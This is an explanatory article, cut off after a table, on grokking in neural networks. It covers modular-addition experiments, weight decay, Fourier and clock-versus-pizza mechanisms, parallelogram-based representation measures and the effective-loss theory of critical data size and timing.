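# Why neural networks generalize late: the effective theory of grokking and the weight-norm explanation

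## What grokking is and the terms needed to explain it

In grokking, a neural network starts to perform well on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. For a while, it answers every training example correctly but does little better than chance on unseen ones. Then, with the data and the training procedure unchanged, its accuracy on unseen examples rises until it is nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*.

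A network that fits its training data but fails on new data has overfitted, and practitioners expect further training to help little, if at all. In runs that show grokking, most would have stopped training long before the network began to generalize.

### The first experiments

Power and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network that underlies language models) to complete the tables of binary operations. A binary operation takes two inputs, a and b, and returns one output, c. Their operations included addition and division of remainders, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The network received each number or permutation as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or ordering to indicate that 5 comes just before 6, so it could learn about a symbol only from the equations containing it. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a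 randomly chosen share of the table's entries and held back the rest for testing.

Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Accuracy on the training half came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps, where a step is one update of the network's weights. Accuracy on the other half barely changed until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. To show how late generalization can begin, the researchers turned off weight decay, a standard aid to generalization, and trained ten times longer than usual. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

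The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. For the composition of permutations, when training used about 25 to 30% of the table, each 1% cut in the data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training examples stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, got shorter. With plenty of data, the delay disappeared, and training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

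These networks evidently had ample capacity to memorize all their training equations, so they could fit them without finding the rule. When Power and colleagues gave wrong answers to as many as 1,000 of the training equations, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, wrong answers included, and their performance on the test entries fell only a little. Some tables were also too hard for the networks to generalize on in the time allowed. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, no network generalized within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

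### Modular addition

Most later work uses a single operation, addition modulo p, where (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) compares it to reading a clock, on which five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. For p = 5, the whole task fits in a table of 25 entries. Here, 15 entries are training examples, and the question marks are test entries.

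| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 |

A network can fit the 15 visible entries by storing them one by one, but this doesn't help it predict the other ten. A network that has learned a regularity can fill in some of them. For example, if it treats a + b and b + a alike, it can fill in row 3, column 4 from the 2 in row 4, column 3. A network that has learned to add modulo 5 can fill in all ten.

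Real experiments use larger tables. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained one-layer transformers on part of the table. Networks trained on 10 or 20% of the pairs did not generalize within 40,000 steps, those trained on 30 to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalized right away. The range of shares that leads to grokking can be narrow. At p = 401, networks trained on 5 or 10% of the pairs never generalized and those trained on 20 or 30% generalized right away, so none of the shares they tried produced a delay.

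### Loss and accuracy

For each input pair, the network scores every possible answer and predicts the one with the highest score. *Accuracy* is the share of examples predicted correctly. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction unchanged, so accuracy is a poor guide for training. Training instead uses a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are and changes smoothly with the weights. The *training loss* is the average loss over the training examples, and the *test loss* is the average over the held-back examples. Training is meant to reduce only the training loss.

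Work on grokking often uses two losses. *Cross-entropy* converts the network's scores into probabilities that sum to one, then takes −ln q, where q is the probability assigned to the correct answer. A network that assigns equal probability to 113 answers has a cross-entropy of ln 113, or about 4.7. The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.01 at q = 0.99. *Squared error* gives each answer a target vector and takes the squared distance between the network's output and the correct answer's vector.

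The choice of loss function affects what it means for a network to have fitted its training data. Squared error can reach exactly zero, at which point fitting the data requires no further change. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, because a network with 100% training accuracy can always lower it by scaling up its scores, which moves the probabilities closer to one. Nanda and colleagues therefore point out that it is wrong to summarize grokking, as is common, as generalizing after reaching zero loss, since the loss can still fall once training accuracy is perfect. Cross-entropy also rises steeply when a network is confident and wrong. In the division run of Power and colleagues, the test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it fell, while test accuracy stayed low.

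### Weights, their size and their decay

The *weights* are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Some of them form the *embeddings*, which are trainable vectors, one vector E_k for each input symbol k. The later layers receive no other information about the symbol. Together, the embeddings are the network's *representation* of its inputs. The *decoder* turns combined embeddings into an answer. The embeddings start out random, so the vectors for 5 and 6 are no more closely related than those for 5 and 90.

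The *weight norm*, w, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A network with only two weights, 3 and 4, would have a weight norm of 5. Training starts from random weights whose typical size follows a standard rule, and the experimenter can multiply them all by a factor called the *initialization scale*, α. Setting α = 2 doubles every starting weight and therefore doubles the starting w.

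*Weight decay* continually pulls the weights toward zero. Most grokking experiments apply it through AdamW, an optimizer that Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, obtained by separating the decay from the part of the update that responds to the loss. In the form used by *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025), with γ for the strength of the decay, each step replaces the weights W as follows:

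W ← W − η(Ĝ + γW) = (1 − ηγ)W − ηĜ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and Ĝ is the direction in which the loss increases, averaged over recent steps and rescaled. Through the factor (1 − ηγ), decay removes the fraction ηγ of each weight at every step, regardless of the data.

Now suppose that the training examples are fitted and Ĝ is practically zero. Only the decay remains, and after t steps the weight norm is

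w(t) = (1 − ηγ)^t · w(0) ≈ w(0) · e^(−ηγt)

The norm decays exponentially, so shrinking it from w₀ to a smaller value w₁ takes ln(w₀/w₁)/(ηγ) steps. Dividing the weight decay by ten therefore multiplies the number of steps by ten. With the common settings η = 0.001 and γ = 1, each step removes 0.1% of the norm, which halves in about 690 steps.

The formula is an idealization because in a real run the training loss also changes the weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) tracked the weight norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 with these settings. The norm rose while the network was overfitting, then fell, and was below its starting value once the network generalized. Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained with the same settings, took around 10,000 steps to generalize. Decay alone would have cut every weight to about one three-thousandth of its size in just 8,000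 steps, and no network could have still fit the training data after that. So for much of the delay, the loss must have been counteracting the decay.

### What grows inside the network

Nanda and colleagues analyzed one of these transformers after training to see how it added. The network had trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. Its embeddings represent a number a mainly through cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), for a handful of whole numbers k called frequencies. Each cosine and sine pair gives a point on a circle, at an angle proportional to a. Adding b rotates the point further, and 113 steps return it to its start, so a + b and its remainder after division by 113 correspond to the same point.

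The later layers carry out the rotation by multiplying waves together, using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for the sine. The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A single frequency would leave little margin, however. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998. At k = 35 the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. This network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four others, trained from different random starts, used three or four each, and the particular frequencies differed from run to run.

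The evidence that the network works this way is unusually good. Deleting everything from the scores except the components at the five frequencies reduced the test loss by 70%, while deleting any one of the five made the loss much higher.

Once the researchers knew the finished mechanism, they looked for it in the saved stages of training, using two measurements. The *restricted loss* measures how well the network does when only the five frequencies are kept in its scores. The *excluded loss* measures how well it does on its training examples when those five are removed, which shows how far it relies on memorization. Training fell into three periods. Up to about step 1,400, the network memorized, and the waves played no part. From step 1,400 to step 9,400, the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall as the network shifted from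 memorization to the waves to produce its training answers. The test loss collapsed only between steps 9,400 and 14,000, as the weights left over from memorization disappeared.

So the jump in test accuracy comes at the end of a gradual process. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the same project, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) argue that this steady progress refutes the idea that the network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it hits one that generalizes. They say the progress doesn't show in the test loss because even a partly memorized solution does very badly on unseen pairs, and its errors hide the effect of the partly formed general mechanism. Pearce and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler task, where a network had to predict whether the first three digits in a string of thirty contained an odd number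 of 1s. Most weights moved smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one, and test performance rose sharply when a form of weight decay removed the last weights attached to the 27 irrelevant digits.

Grokking does not always require weight decay. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another safeguard against overfitting, such as randomly switching off neurons during training. But the division run of Power and colleagues used no weight decay and still generalized eventually. Nanda and colleagues speculate that bursts of instability in the optimizer can have the same effect as weight decay.

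The two measurements work only in hindsight, because nobody knows which five frequencies to track until the network has finished training. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, ranks grokking as the most complete demonstration that internal measurements can reveal a change before behavior does. Safety researchers took an interest because if a network can build a new mechanism while its training loss stays flat, a dangerous ability could form without any sign in the loss its developers monitor.

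### Three questions

A description of the mechanism a trained network ends up with leaves three questions open. Why does the network generalize at all, when memorizing the training data would also give a low training loss? Why does it need a minimum amount of data, and why does the delay grow so steeply as the dataset shrinks toward that minimum? Why does generalization come so long after the network fits the training data?

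Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, physicists at MIT, posed all three questions in *Towards Understanding Grokking* in May 2022. They traced generalization to structure that forms in the embeddings, and they derived the minimum amount of data from a simplified "effective" loss that governs how this structure forms. They also mapped the training settings that produce the delay, but they explained less about why generalization takes so long. Three of them took up that question in October. Their paper *Omnigrok* attributed the delay to a weight norm that is too large when the network fits its training data and shrinks only slowly afterward.

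## How structure in the embeddings produces generalization

To find out why a network generalizes at all, Liu and colleagues studied a model much simpler than a transformer. It adds the embeddings of its two inputs and passes the sum to a small decoder:

(a, b) ↦ Dec(E_a + E_b)

The task is ordinary, non-modular addition of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Because i + j and j + i produce the same vector sum, they count as one example, so there are p(p + 1)/2 examples, or 55 for p = 10. In the squared-error version, the target for each answer c is a fixed random vector Y_c, so the targets contain no information about the numerical order of the answers.

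Building vector addition into the network assumes only that the order of the inputs doesn't matter. Any function of two inputs that ignores their order can be written as ρ(φ(x) + φ(y)) for some functions ρ and φ. Multiplication of positive numbers, for instance, is exp(ln x + ln y). The network still has to learn useful embeddings (φ) and a decoder (ρ) to match.

### Parallelograms

Four symbols i, j, m and n form a *parallelogram* if

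|(E_i + E_j) − (E_m + E_n)| ≤ δ

where δ is a small tolerance for numerical error, which the proofs below set to zero. Rearranging gives E_i − E_m = E_n − E_j, so two opposite sides are equal and parallel, with i and j at opposite corners.

Suppose that 6 + 8 is a training example, 5 + 9 is not, and the four embeddings form a parallelogram. The decoder then receives the same vector for both pairs. Since it has learned to output Y₁₄ for 6 + 8, it also outputs Y₁₄ for 5 + 9, which is correct.

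Two short propositions connect parallelograms to the training data. The first assumes zero training loss. If the training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) form an exact parallelogram, then

Y_{i+j} = Dec(E_i + E_j) = Dec(E_m + E_n) = Y_{m+n}

Different answers have different targets, so i + j = m + n. Liu and colleagues state this for any parallelogram, but the proof only works if both pairs are in the training data, because zero training loss does not constrain the output for a held-out pair.

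The converse also needs the decoder to be *injective*, meaning it never gives the same output for two different inputs. If training pairs (i, j) and (m, n) have the same sum, zero training loss implies Dec(E_i + E_j) = Dec(E_m + E_n). Injectivity then implies E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, so the four embeddings must form a parallelogram.

Injectivity is a strong assumption. For p = 10, random embeddings produce 55 different vector sums, but there are only 19 possible answers. A flexible decoder can still fit the data by mapping many different vectors to the same answer. In this model, that is memorization, and injectivity rules it out. The converse therefore describes the embeddings of a network that doesn't memorize. Liu and colleagues study the dynamics of the embeddings separately, using the effective loss to address why training should move them toward parallelograms.

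### Measuring the structure

The *representation quality index* (RQI) is the share of the permitted parallelograms that the embeddings actually form:

RQI = |P(R)| / |P₀|

P₀ is the set of all parallelograms that join two pairs with equal sums, and P(R) is the set of those present in the representation R. For p = 10, P₀ has 70 members. Evenly spaced embeddings on a line, E_k = a + kb, form all 70, so their RQI is 1. Random embeddings almost certainly form none.

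Liu and colleagues used the same parallelograms to calculate a *predicted accuracy*. They counted the training pairs and every other pair that forms a parallelogram with one of them, then divided by the number of possible pairs. The result covers both training and held-back pairs, so a network that only memorizes 33 of 55 examples scores 60%.

They then trained networks for p = 10 with one-dimensional embeddings, varying the share of training data and the random seed. The predicted accuracy, which ignores how the decoder handles held-back pairs, agreed well with the measured accuracy. They show this agreement in a scatter plot but do not quantify it. In this setting, parallelograms seem to account for nearly all the generalization. The setting favors the theory, though, because a one-dimensional embedding has no spare dimensions for the decoder to ignore.

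### How equal sums force a line

When p = 6, for example, a few training pairs can determine all the embeddings. The step from one number's embedding to the next is d_k = E_{k+1} − E_k. There are five steps, d₀ to d₄, and each equation below makes two of them equal.

| Training pairs | Equation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 | E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁ | d₀ = d₁ |
| 2 + 4 and 3 + 3 | E₂ + E₄ = 2E₃ | d₂ = d₃ |
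| 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 | E₀ + E₄ = E₁ + E₃ | d₀ = d₃ |
| 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 | E₁ + E₅ = E₂ + E₄ | d₁ = d₄ |

Together, the four equations make all five steps equal, so the embeddings lie evenly spaced on a line. Only the starting point and the step remain free.

Liu and colleagues say that this takes 8 of the 21 examples, but their list contains 2 + 4 twice, so seven are enough. Six are also enough if they are the three pairs that sum to 4 and the three that sum to 5. Five are too few, because the line requires four independent equations. A group of g pairs with the same sum gives g − 1 independent equations, and no sum has more than three pairs, so five pairs give at most three equations.

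Even when the embeddings form a perfect line, the network may not get every pair right. The seven pairs in the table contain only three answers: 2, 4 and 6. The line lets the network answer one new pair, 2 + 2, because it has the same vector sum as 0 + 4. But the network cannot answer pairs that sum to 5, for example, because the target for 5 is a random vector that was not in the training data. So the RQI is 1 while the predicted accuracy is only 8 out of 21, or 38%. To get every pair right, the network also needs at least one example of each of the eight missing answers, which brings the total to at least 15 pairs.

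Liu and colleagues worked out which parallelograms an ideal network would form from each training set, including those that follow only from combining several equations. Trained networks usually formed far fewer. For p = 4, they used training data that should force the embeddings onto a line. Depending on the settings and the random seed, the networks learned arrangements that satisfied all, some or none of the three possible equations. Networks formed more parallelograms when the embeddings learned faster than the decoder.

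### Structure that the index misses

A network can generalize perfectly with an RQI near zero. Suppose the embedding of each number k has 256 dimensions, with k in the first and random values in the other 255. A decoder that reads only the first dimension can add correctly. But E_i + E_j and E_m + E_n differ in the other 255 dimensions even when i + j = m + n, so the embeddings form no parallelograms. This decoder is not injective, since it gives the same output for any two vectors that agree in the first dimension.

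Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave open how to define an index that takes the decoder into account. Later work has used other measures. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* (2026) measures representation quality at each layer of networks that learn the algebra of complex numbers whose components are remainders modulo 7. Quality stayed fairly low before grokking and rose sharply as the network began to generalize. When training data were scarce, test accuracy rose along with quality. This correlation supports the general link between structure and generalization but does not show that structure causes generalization.

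Modular addition causes a deeper difficulty. When Liu and colleagues trained the toy model on it, the embeddings formed a circle, and a circle contains none of the parallelograms the theory calls for. On a clock face with 12 as 0, these pairs all sum to 4 modulo 12:

- 2 + 2 has its midpoint on the rim, at 2 o'clock.
- 1 + 3 has its midpoint 87% of the way from the center to 2 o'clock.
- 0 + 4 has its midpoint halfway to 2 o'clock.
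- 5 + 11 has its midpoint at the center.
- 6 + 10, 7 + 9 and 8 + 8 continue on the other side, toward 8 o'clock.

The seven midpoints lie at different places on one line. Two different chords of a circle share a midpoint only if both are diameters. With an odd number of points there are no diameters, so the RQI of a perfect circle is exactly zero when δ = 0. With an even number, the diameters form parallelograms, but these join pairs with different answers. On the clock face, 0 + 6 and 3 + 9 both have their midpoint at the center, though the answers are 6 and 0.

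To add correctly, the decoder must give the same answer for all the points along such a line. Liu and colleagues noticed that their decoder divided the plane into regions shaped like pizza slices, and suggested basing the measure of distance on these regions, so that points within a slice count as close. This preserves the idea of a parallelogram but makes it less informative. If two sums count as equal whenever the decoder gives the same answer for both, then every network that generalizes has perfect parallelograms by definition.

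### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, worked out how a decoder can read the slices. Put the number a on the circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is the frequency. The midpoint of two embeddings is then

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

Its direction depends on the sum a + b, but only through half the required angle, and its distance from the center depends on the difference a − b. Absolute values can fix the angle. For any t, |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, so taking the absolute values of the two coordinates and subtracting gives roughly

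|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

This doubles the angle and merges the two opposite slices. A similar combination gives the sine, and the score for a candidate answer c becomes |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)). Zhong and colleagues call this the *pizza* algorithm. They use the name *clock* algorithm for the mechanism that Nanda's team found, which multiplies waves and has no factor that depends on a − b. ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can easily produce absolute values, but multiplication is harder to build from them.

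The extra factor is a weakness because it is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, which makes all the scores small. Zhong and colleagues tested for this at p = 59 by deleting everything from trained networks' embeddings except selected circles. In a transformer with its attention held constant, one circle gave only 32.8% accuracy and three gave 91.4%. Adding three more circles, spaced to work best for the pairs the others get wrong, raised accuracy to 100%. A standard transformer reached 100% with three circles. For the constant-attention network reduced to one circle, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula 75%.

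Researchers dispute whether these are really two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) reexamined trained networks published by Zhong and colleagues, grouping the neurons by frequency and looking at each group's input in the first layer after attention. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, more than 99% of the variation in these inputs lay in two dimensions, where the inputs formed the same filled disc as the sums E_a + E_b. The team found the same pattern across hundreds of networks and concluded that the clock algorithm does not arise naturally in practice.

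The output scores can still resemble a clock network's. *Distance irrelevance*, a measure from Zhong and colleagues, is low when the score for the correct answer depends mainly on a − b. They reported 0.17 for their pizza network and 0.85 for their clock network, and set the boundary between the two types at 0.6. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports values between 0.976 and 0.990 for networks trained at p = 31 under several learning rules. It also shows that a good fit to one formula is weak evidence that a network uses it, because the clock's waves explain 81% of the variation in an artificial pizza network's scores, and vice versa. These results need not contradict the disc, since later layers can remove the dependence on a − b.

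In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report that in all the variants, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of neighbors on its own circle, and combining several circles singles out one number. The number of circles needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

The disc partly supports the theory of Liu and colleagues. It suggests that transformers work with E_a + E_b, as the toy model assumes. But it also means that the transformers' decoders generalize by using directions within the disc, without any of the exact coincidences that RQI counts.

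### When order matters

The toy model cannot represent an operation in which a ∘ b differs from b ∘ a. The smallest group with such an operation is S₃, which consists of the six ways of rearranging three objects and so has 36 ordered pairs of elements. Liu and colleagues gave each element of S₃ a trainable 3 × 3 matrix and passed the matrix product E_aE_b to the decoder. Elements a, b, c and d form a generalized parallelogram if E_aE_b = E_cE_d within a tolerance.

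New parallelograms are harder to deduce here. With vectors, two are enough: adding E_a + E_d = E_b + E_c to E_c + E_f = E_d + E_e gives E_a + E_f = E_b + E_e. With matrices, the corresponding equations E_aE_d = E_bE_c and E_fE_c = E_eE_d lead only to

E_b⁻¹E_a = E_cE_d⁻¹ = E_f⁻¹E_e

This doesn't make any two products of embeddings equal, so it doesn't determine the answer to any new question. A third parallelogram, E_eE_h = E_fE_g, extends the chain of equalities to E_gE_h⁻¹, which implies that E_aE_h = E_bE_g.

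In the experiments, the networks answered more held-back pairs correctly than their parallelograms could explain, so the predicted accuracy was only a lower bound. Liu and colleagues inferred that another mechanism must also contribute.

Larger permutation groups provide examples of what it might be. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) analyzed networks that had grokked the permutations of five and six objects. Every network had at least two neurons that tracked whether the combined permutation was even or odd, which depends only on whether each input is even or odd. Other neurons helped rule out particular positions for particular objects, and enough of these exclusions leave only one possible permutation. Both kinds of information transfer to unseen pairs without requiring two products of embeddings to be equal. The evidence for S₃ is indirect,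 however, because these networks had separate embeddings for the left and right inputs and no built-in matrix product.

### The circle in a transformer

Liu and colleagues also looked for structure in the 256-dimensional embeddings of a transformer that learned addition modulo 53. They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions in which the embeddings spread out most, then plotted the embeddings along them. The plot showed no pattern while the network was overfitting, but the points formed a circle when it reached perfect generalization.

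This plot is weaker evidence than the toy result, where the accuracy predicted from the parallelograms could have turned out wrong. The plot gives no such prediction, and it shows only two of 256 dimensions. Liu and colleagues point out that no method of reducing dimensions is guaranteed to find structure, so a shapeless plot would not prove that structure is absent. The plot is informative because the circle appears in the plane where the points vary most. A circle in some other plane would mean little, since even 53 random points in 256 dimensions have an exact, if small, circular projection onto a suitably chosen plane.

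A further test showed that the network uses these directions. When Liu and colleagues projected the embeddings onto only the first few principal components found at the end of training, the network still reached 99% accuracy.

*Topological Signatures of Grokking* (Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2026) later searched for loops in the full embedding space instead of a two-dimensional plot. The method connects all points closer together than some distance, then gradually increases that distance and records each loop's persistence, the range of distances over which it lasts before filling in. In transformers learning addition modulo 197, the longest-lasting loop had a persistence of about 0.08 during memorization and 0.20 to 0.25 after generalization. In control runs with up to 10% of the training answers shuffled, the networks still grokked and the loop still grew. With 20% or more shuffled,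 they memorized without generalizing, and the link between the loop and test accuracy largely disappeared.

The timing gives less support to the idea that the circle produces generalization. In Tang and colleagues' transformers, test accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before the geometry did, while in simpler networks without attention the two changed together. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that in studies of modular addition, the last layer usually becomes visibly organized before the embeddings settle. But *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports patterns in the similarities between embeddings that were visible long before grokking. A useful circle may form early but stay hidden until the other dimensions shrink, which would reconcile these findings. It would also fit Liu and colleagues' own measurements, in which the effective number of embedding dimensions rose until generalization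 and fell sharply only afterward.

Experiments that interfere with the embeddings are better evidence of cause than the order in which events occur. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, freezing the embeddings at their random starting values suppressed grokking. Those networks evidently needed to change their embeddings, though not necessarily into circles. Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings, by their strict criterion, in only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained and in 6 to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and many of these also reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs.

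## The effective loss and its predictions of data and time

Parallelograms explain how a network can answer pairs it has never seen, but not why training would produce them. To explain that, Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea of an *effective theory* from physics. An effective theory describes a system through the few quantities that matter at one scale and ignores the rest. For example, physicists can treat a falling stone as accelerating at a constant rate. This ignores the fact that gravity weakens slightly with height, but it works well near the ground.

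The true training loss depends on every weight in the network. The theory replaces it with an *effective loss* that depends only on the embeddings, and uses this loss to predict how much data the network needs and how quickly the structure forms.

### The loss and what it conserves

The effective loss is

ℓ_eff = ℓ₀ / Z₀

where

ℓ₀ = the average of |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² over P₀(D)

Z₀ = Σ_k |E_k|²

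D is the training set, and P₀(D) contains every parallelogram that joins two training pairs with the same sum. Each term in ℓ₀ measures how far one of these parallelograms is from closing. Z₀ is the total squared size of the embeddings. The embeddings in these formulas are normalized, which means that their mean has been subtracted and their spread rescaled to a fixed value. They move in the direction that lowers the effective loss fastest:

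dE_k/dt = −∂ℓ_eff/∂E_k

Dividing by Z₀ prevents the loss from falling simply because the embeddings shrink toward a single point, where all parallelograms close trivially. Doubling every embedding quadruples both ℓ₀ and Z₀, so rescaling the embeddings doesn't change ℓ_eff.

Differentiating the quotient gives the full equation of motion:

dE_k/dt = −(1/Z₀) ∂ℓ₀/∂E_k + (2ℓ₀/Z₀²) E_k

Taking the dot product of each equation with 2E_k and adding the results gives the rate of change of the total size, Z₀. Because ℓ₀ is quadratic in the embeddings, Σ_k E_k · ∂ℓ₀/∂E_k = 2ℓ₀, so the two terms in this rate are −4ℓ₀/Z₀ and +4ℓ₀/Z₀. They cancel, so Z₀ stays constant and embeddings that start apart can never collapse to a point.

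For the mean, add up the equations as they stand. Every parallelogram contains two embeddings with a plus sign and two with a minus sign, so its pushes cancel and the first term vanishes. With C = Σ_k E_k, this leaves

dC/dt = (2ℓ₀/Z₀²) C

If C starts at zero, it stays there, but a nonzero C grows for as long as ℓ₀ is positive. The proof by Liu and colleagues omits the term on the right and so wrongly concludes that any C is conserved. The error doesn't matter here because normalized embeddings have a mean of zero, which makes C zero.

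They simplify the dynamics in a similar way. If R is the list of all the embeddings and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ₀ divided by Z₀, the full equation is

dR/dt = −HR + (2ℓ₀/Z₀²) R

The paper works with dR/dt = −HR, which leaves out the term (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)R from the full equation. That term is proportional to R, so it changes the size of the arrangement but not its shape. If Q solves dQ/dt = −HQ and the number g(t) satisfies dg/dt = (2ℓ₀/Z₀²)g, then R = gQ solves the full equation, and R and Q have the same shape at every moment. The theory is about shape, so the linear equation is good enough.

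### How much data fixes a line

The effective loss is zero when the embeddings satisfy the linear equation E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n for every parallelogram (i, j, m, n) in P₀(D). The same equations apply to each coordinate of the embeddings, so it is enough to consider one-dimensional embeddings, which consist of p unknown numbers.

The number of *degrees of freedom* is p minus the number of independent equations. It is at least two, because an evenly spaced line satisfies all the equations for any starting point and step. If exactly two remain, the embeddings must form such a line. If three or more remain, other arrangements also have zero effective loss, and the theory gives no reason to expect the line instead of them. The critical data size is therefore the amount of training data that supplies p − 2 independent equations.

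For p = 10, that means eight equations. Liu and colleagues calculated the probability that a random training set determines the line, and found that it rises sharply when the set contains about 22 of the 55 pairs, or 40%.

A counting estimate, not in their paper, shows where this number comes from. Since g training pairs with the same sum give g − 1 independent equations, the total is at most the number of training pairs minus the number of different sums among them. Suppose each pair enters the training set with probability 0.4. A sum that can be made in k ways is then missing with probability 0.6^k. Across the 19 possible sums, this gives an average of 22 training pairs with about 13.5 different sums, and so about 8.5 equations, just above the eight needed. (Drawing exactly 22 pairs gives 13.7 sums and 8.3 equations.) The same estimate gives 5.1 equations at a training fraction of 0.3 and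 12.3 at 0.5. Some equations follow from others, so an average slightly above eight does not guarantee a line.

The trained networks changed behavior at about the same training fraction. Liu and colleagues counted the steps each network took to reach an RQI above 0.95, meaning that more than 95% of the possible parallelograms had formed. They found a transition at a training fraction near 0.4, below which runs tended not to reach that RQI within the 10,000 steps allowed. In their matrix version of the model, which learned the six permutations of three objects, the transition came at about half of the 36 pairs.

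The figure of 0.4 is specific to random training sets at p = 10. The ten pairs that sum to 8 or 9 would be enough on their own. The fraction also falls as p grows. There are only 2p − 1 possible sums, so any 3p − 3 pairs give at least p − 2 equations. At p = 97, 3p − 3 pairs make up 6% of the table. Redundant equations would raise the threshold somewhat, but it would stay far below 40%. Liu and colleagues say that their threshold also agrees with the findings of Power's team, whose tables were much larger. Since the predicted fraction depends on the size of the table, a similar percentage there would not support the theory.

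As in the example with p = 6, a determined line does not guarantee correct answers, because some sums may never appear in training. When the training set is a random 40% of the pairs, about 11 of the 55 pairs have sums that are missing from it, so accuracy on the whole table would be around 80%. The paper's statement that a unique line "would result in perfect generalization" holds only if the training set also includes every possible sum.

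*GenEFT* (Baek, Liu and Tegmark, 2024) uses a different definition of *critical data size*, based on information. Its networks learned yes-or-no relations between 30 items, such as whether two numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Each answer supplies at most one bit, so a network needs at least as many examples as there are bits in a description of the relation. Assigning 30 items to three classes takes about 48 bits and ordering them takes about 108, while there are 900 possible examples. Real networks needed more examples than this minimum, partly because examples give overlapping information and partly because the network must also learn what kind of relation it is learning. Building the right comparison into the decoder brought the number needed closer to the minimum. Similar help lowers the threshold for addition, since the toy model adds the embeddings from the start.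 The circuit-efficiency explanation defines critical data size differently again, by whether memorizing or generalizing needs the smaller weight norm.

### How fast the line forms

The linear equation also gives a time scale. The matrix H has p eigenvectors, which are patterns of displacement that shrink without changing shape. A pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt). In order of size, the first two eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, are always zero, because shifting or stretching a line costs nothing. If the data determine a line, the third is positive, and every departure from the line dies away at rate λ₃ or faster. The slowest one takes a time of 1/λ₃ to shrink by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With learning rate η for the embeddings, this corresponds to

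n_h = 1/(λ₃η) steps

Liu and colleagues call λ₃ the *grokking rate*. When the data leave more than two degrees of freedom, λ₃ is zero and the line forms only by chance.

The case p = 4 is small enough to work out by hand. Only three equations are possible:

- E₀ − 2E₁ + E₂ = 0, from the pairs 0 + 2 and 1 + 1
- E₀ − E₁ − E₂ + E₃ = 0, from 0 + 3 and 1 + 2
- E₁ − 2E₂ + E₃ = 0, from 1 + 3 and 2 + 2

Let A be the matrix whose rows are the coefficients of the equations in the training data. The sum of the squared mismatches is then RᵀAᵀAR, so the eigenvalues of AᵀA determine the rates. With all three equations, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 6 and 10. Because ℓ₀ is an average, we divide them by the number of equations, so the slowest nonzero rate is 6/3 = 2. The table's rates omit a factor of 2/Z₀ common to all rows.

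| Equations in the training data | Eigenvalues of AᵀA | Slowest rate | Time, relative to all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0, 0, 6, 10 | 2 | 1 |
| First and second | 0, 0, 2.76, 7.24 | 1.38 | 1.45 |
| First and third | 0, 0, 2, 10 | 1 | 2 |
| First only | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0 | Never |

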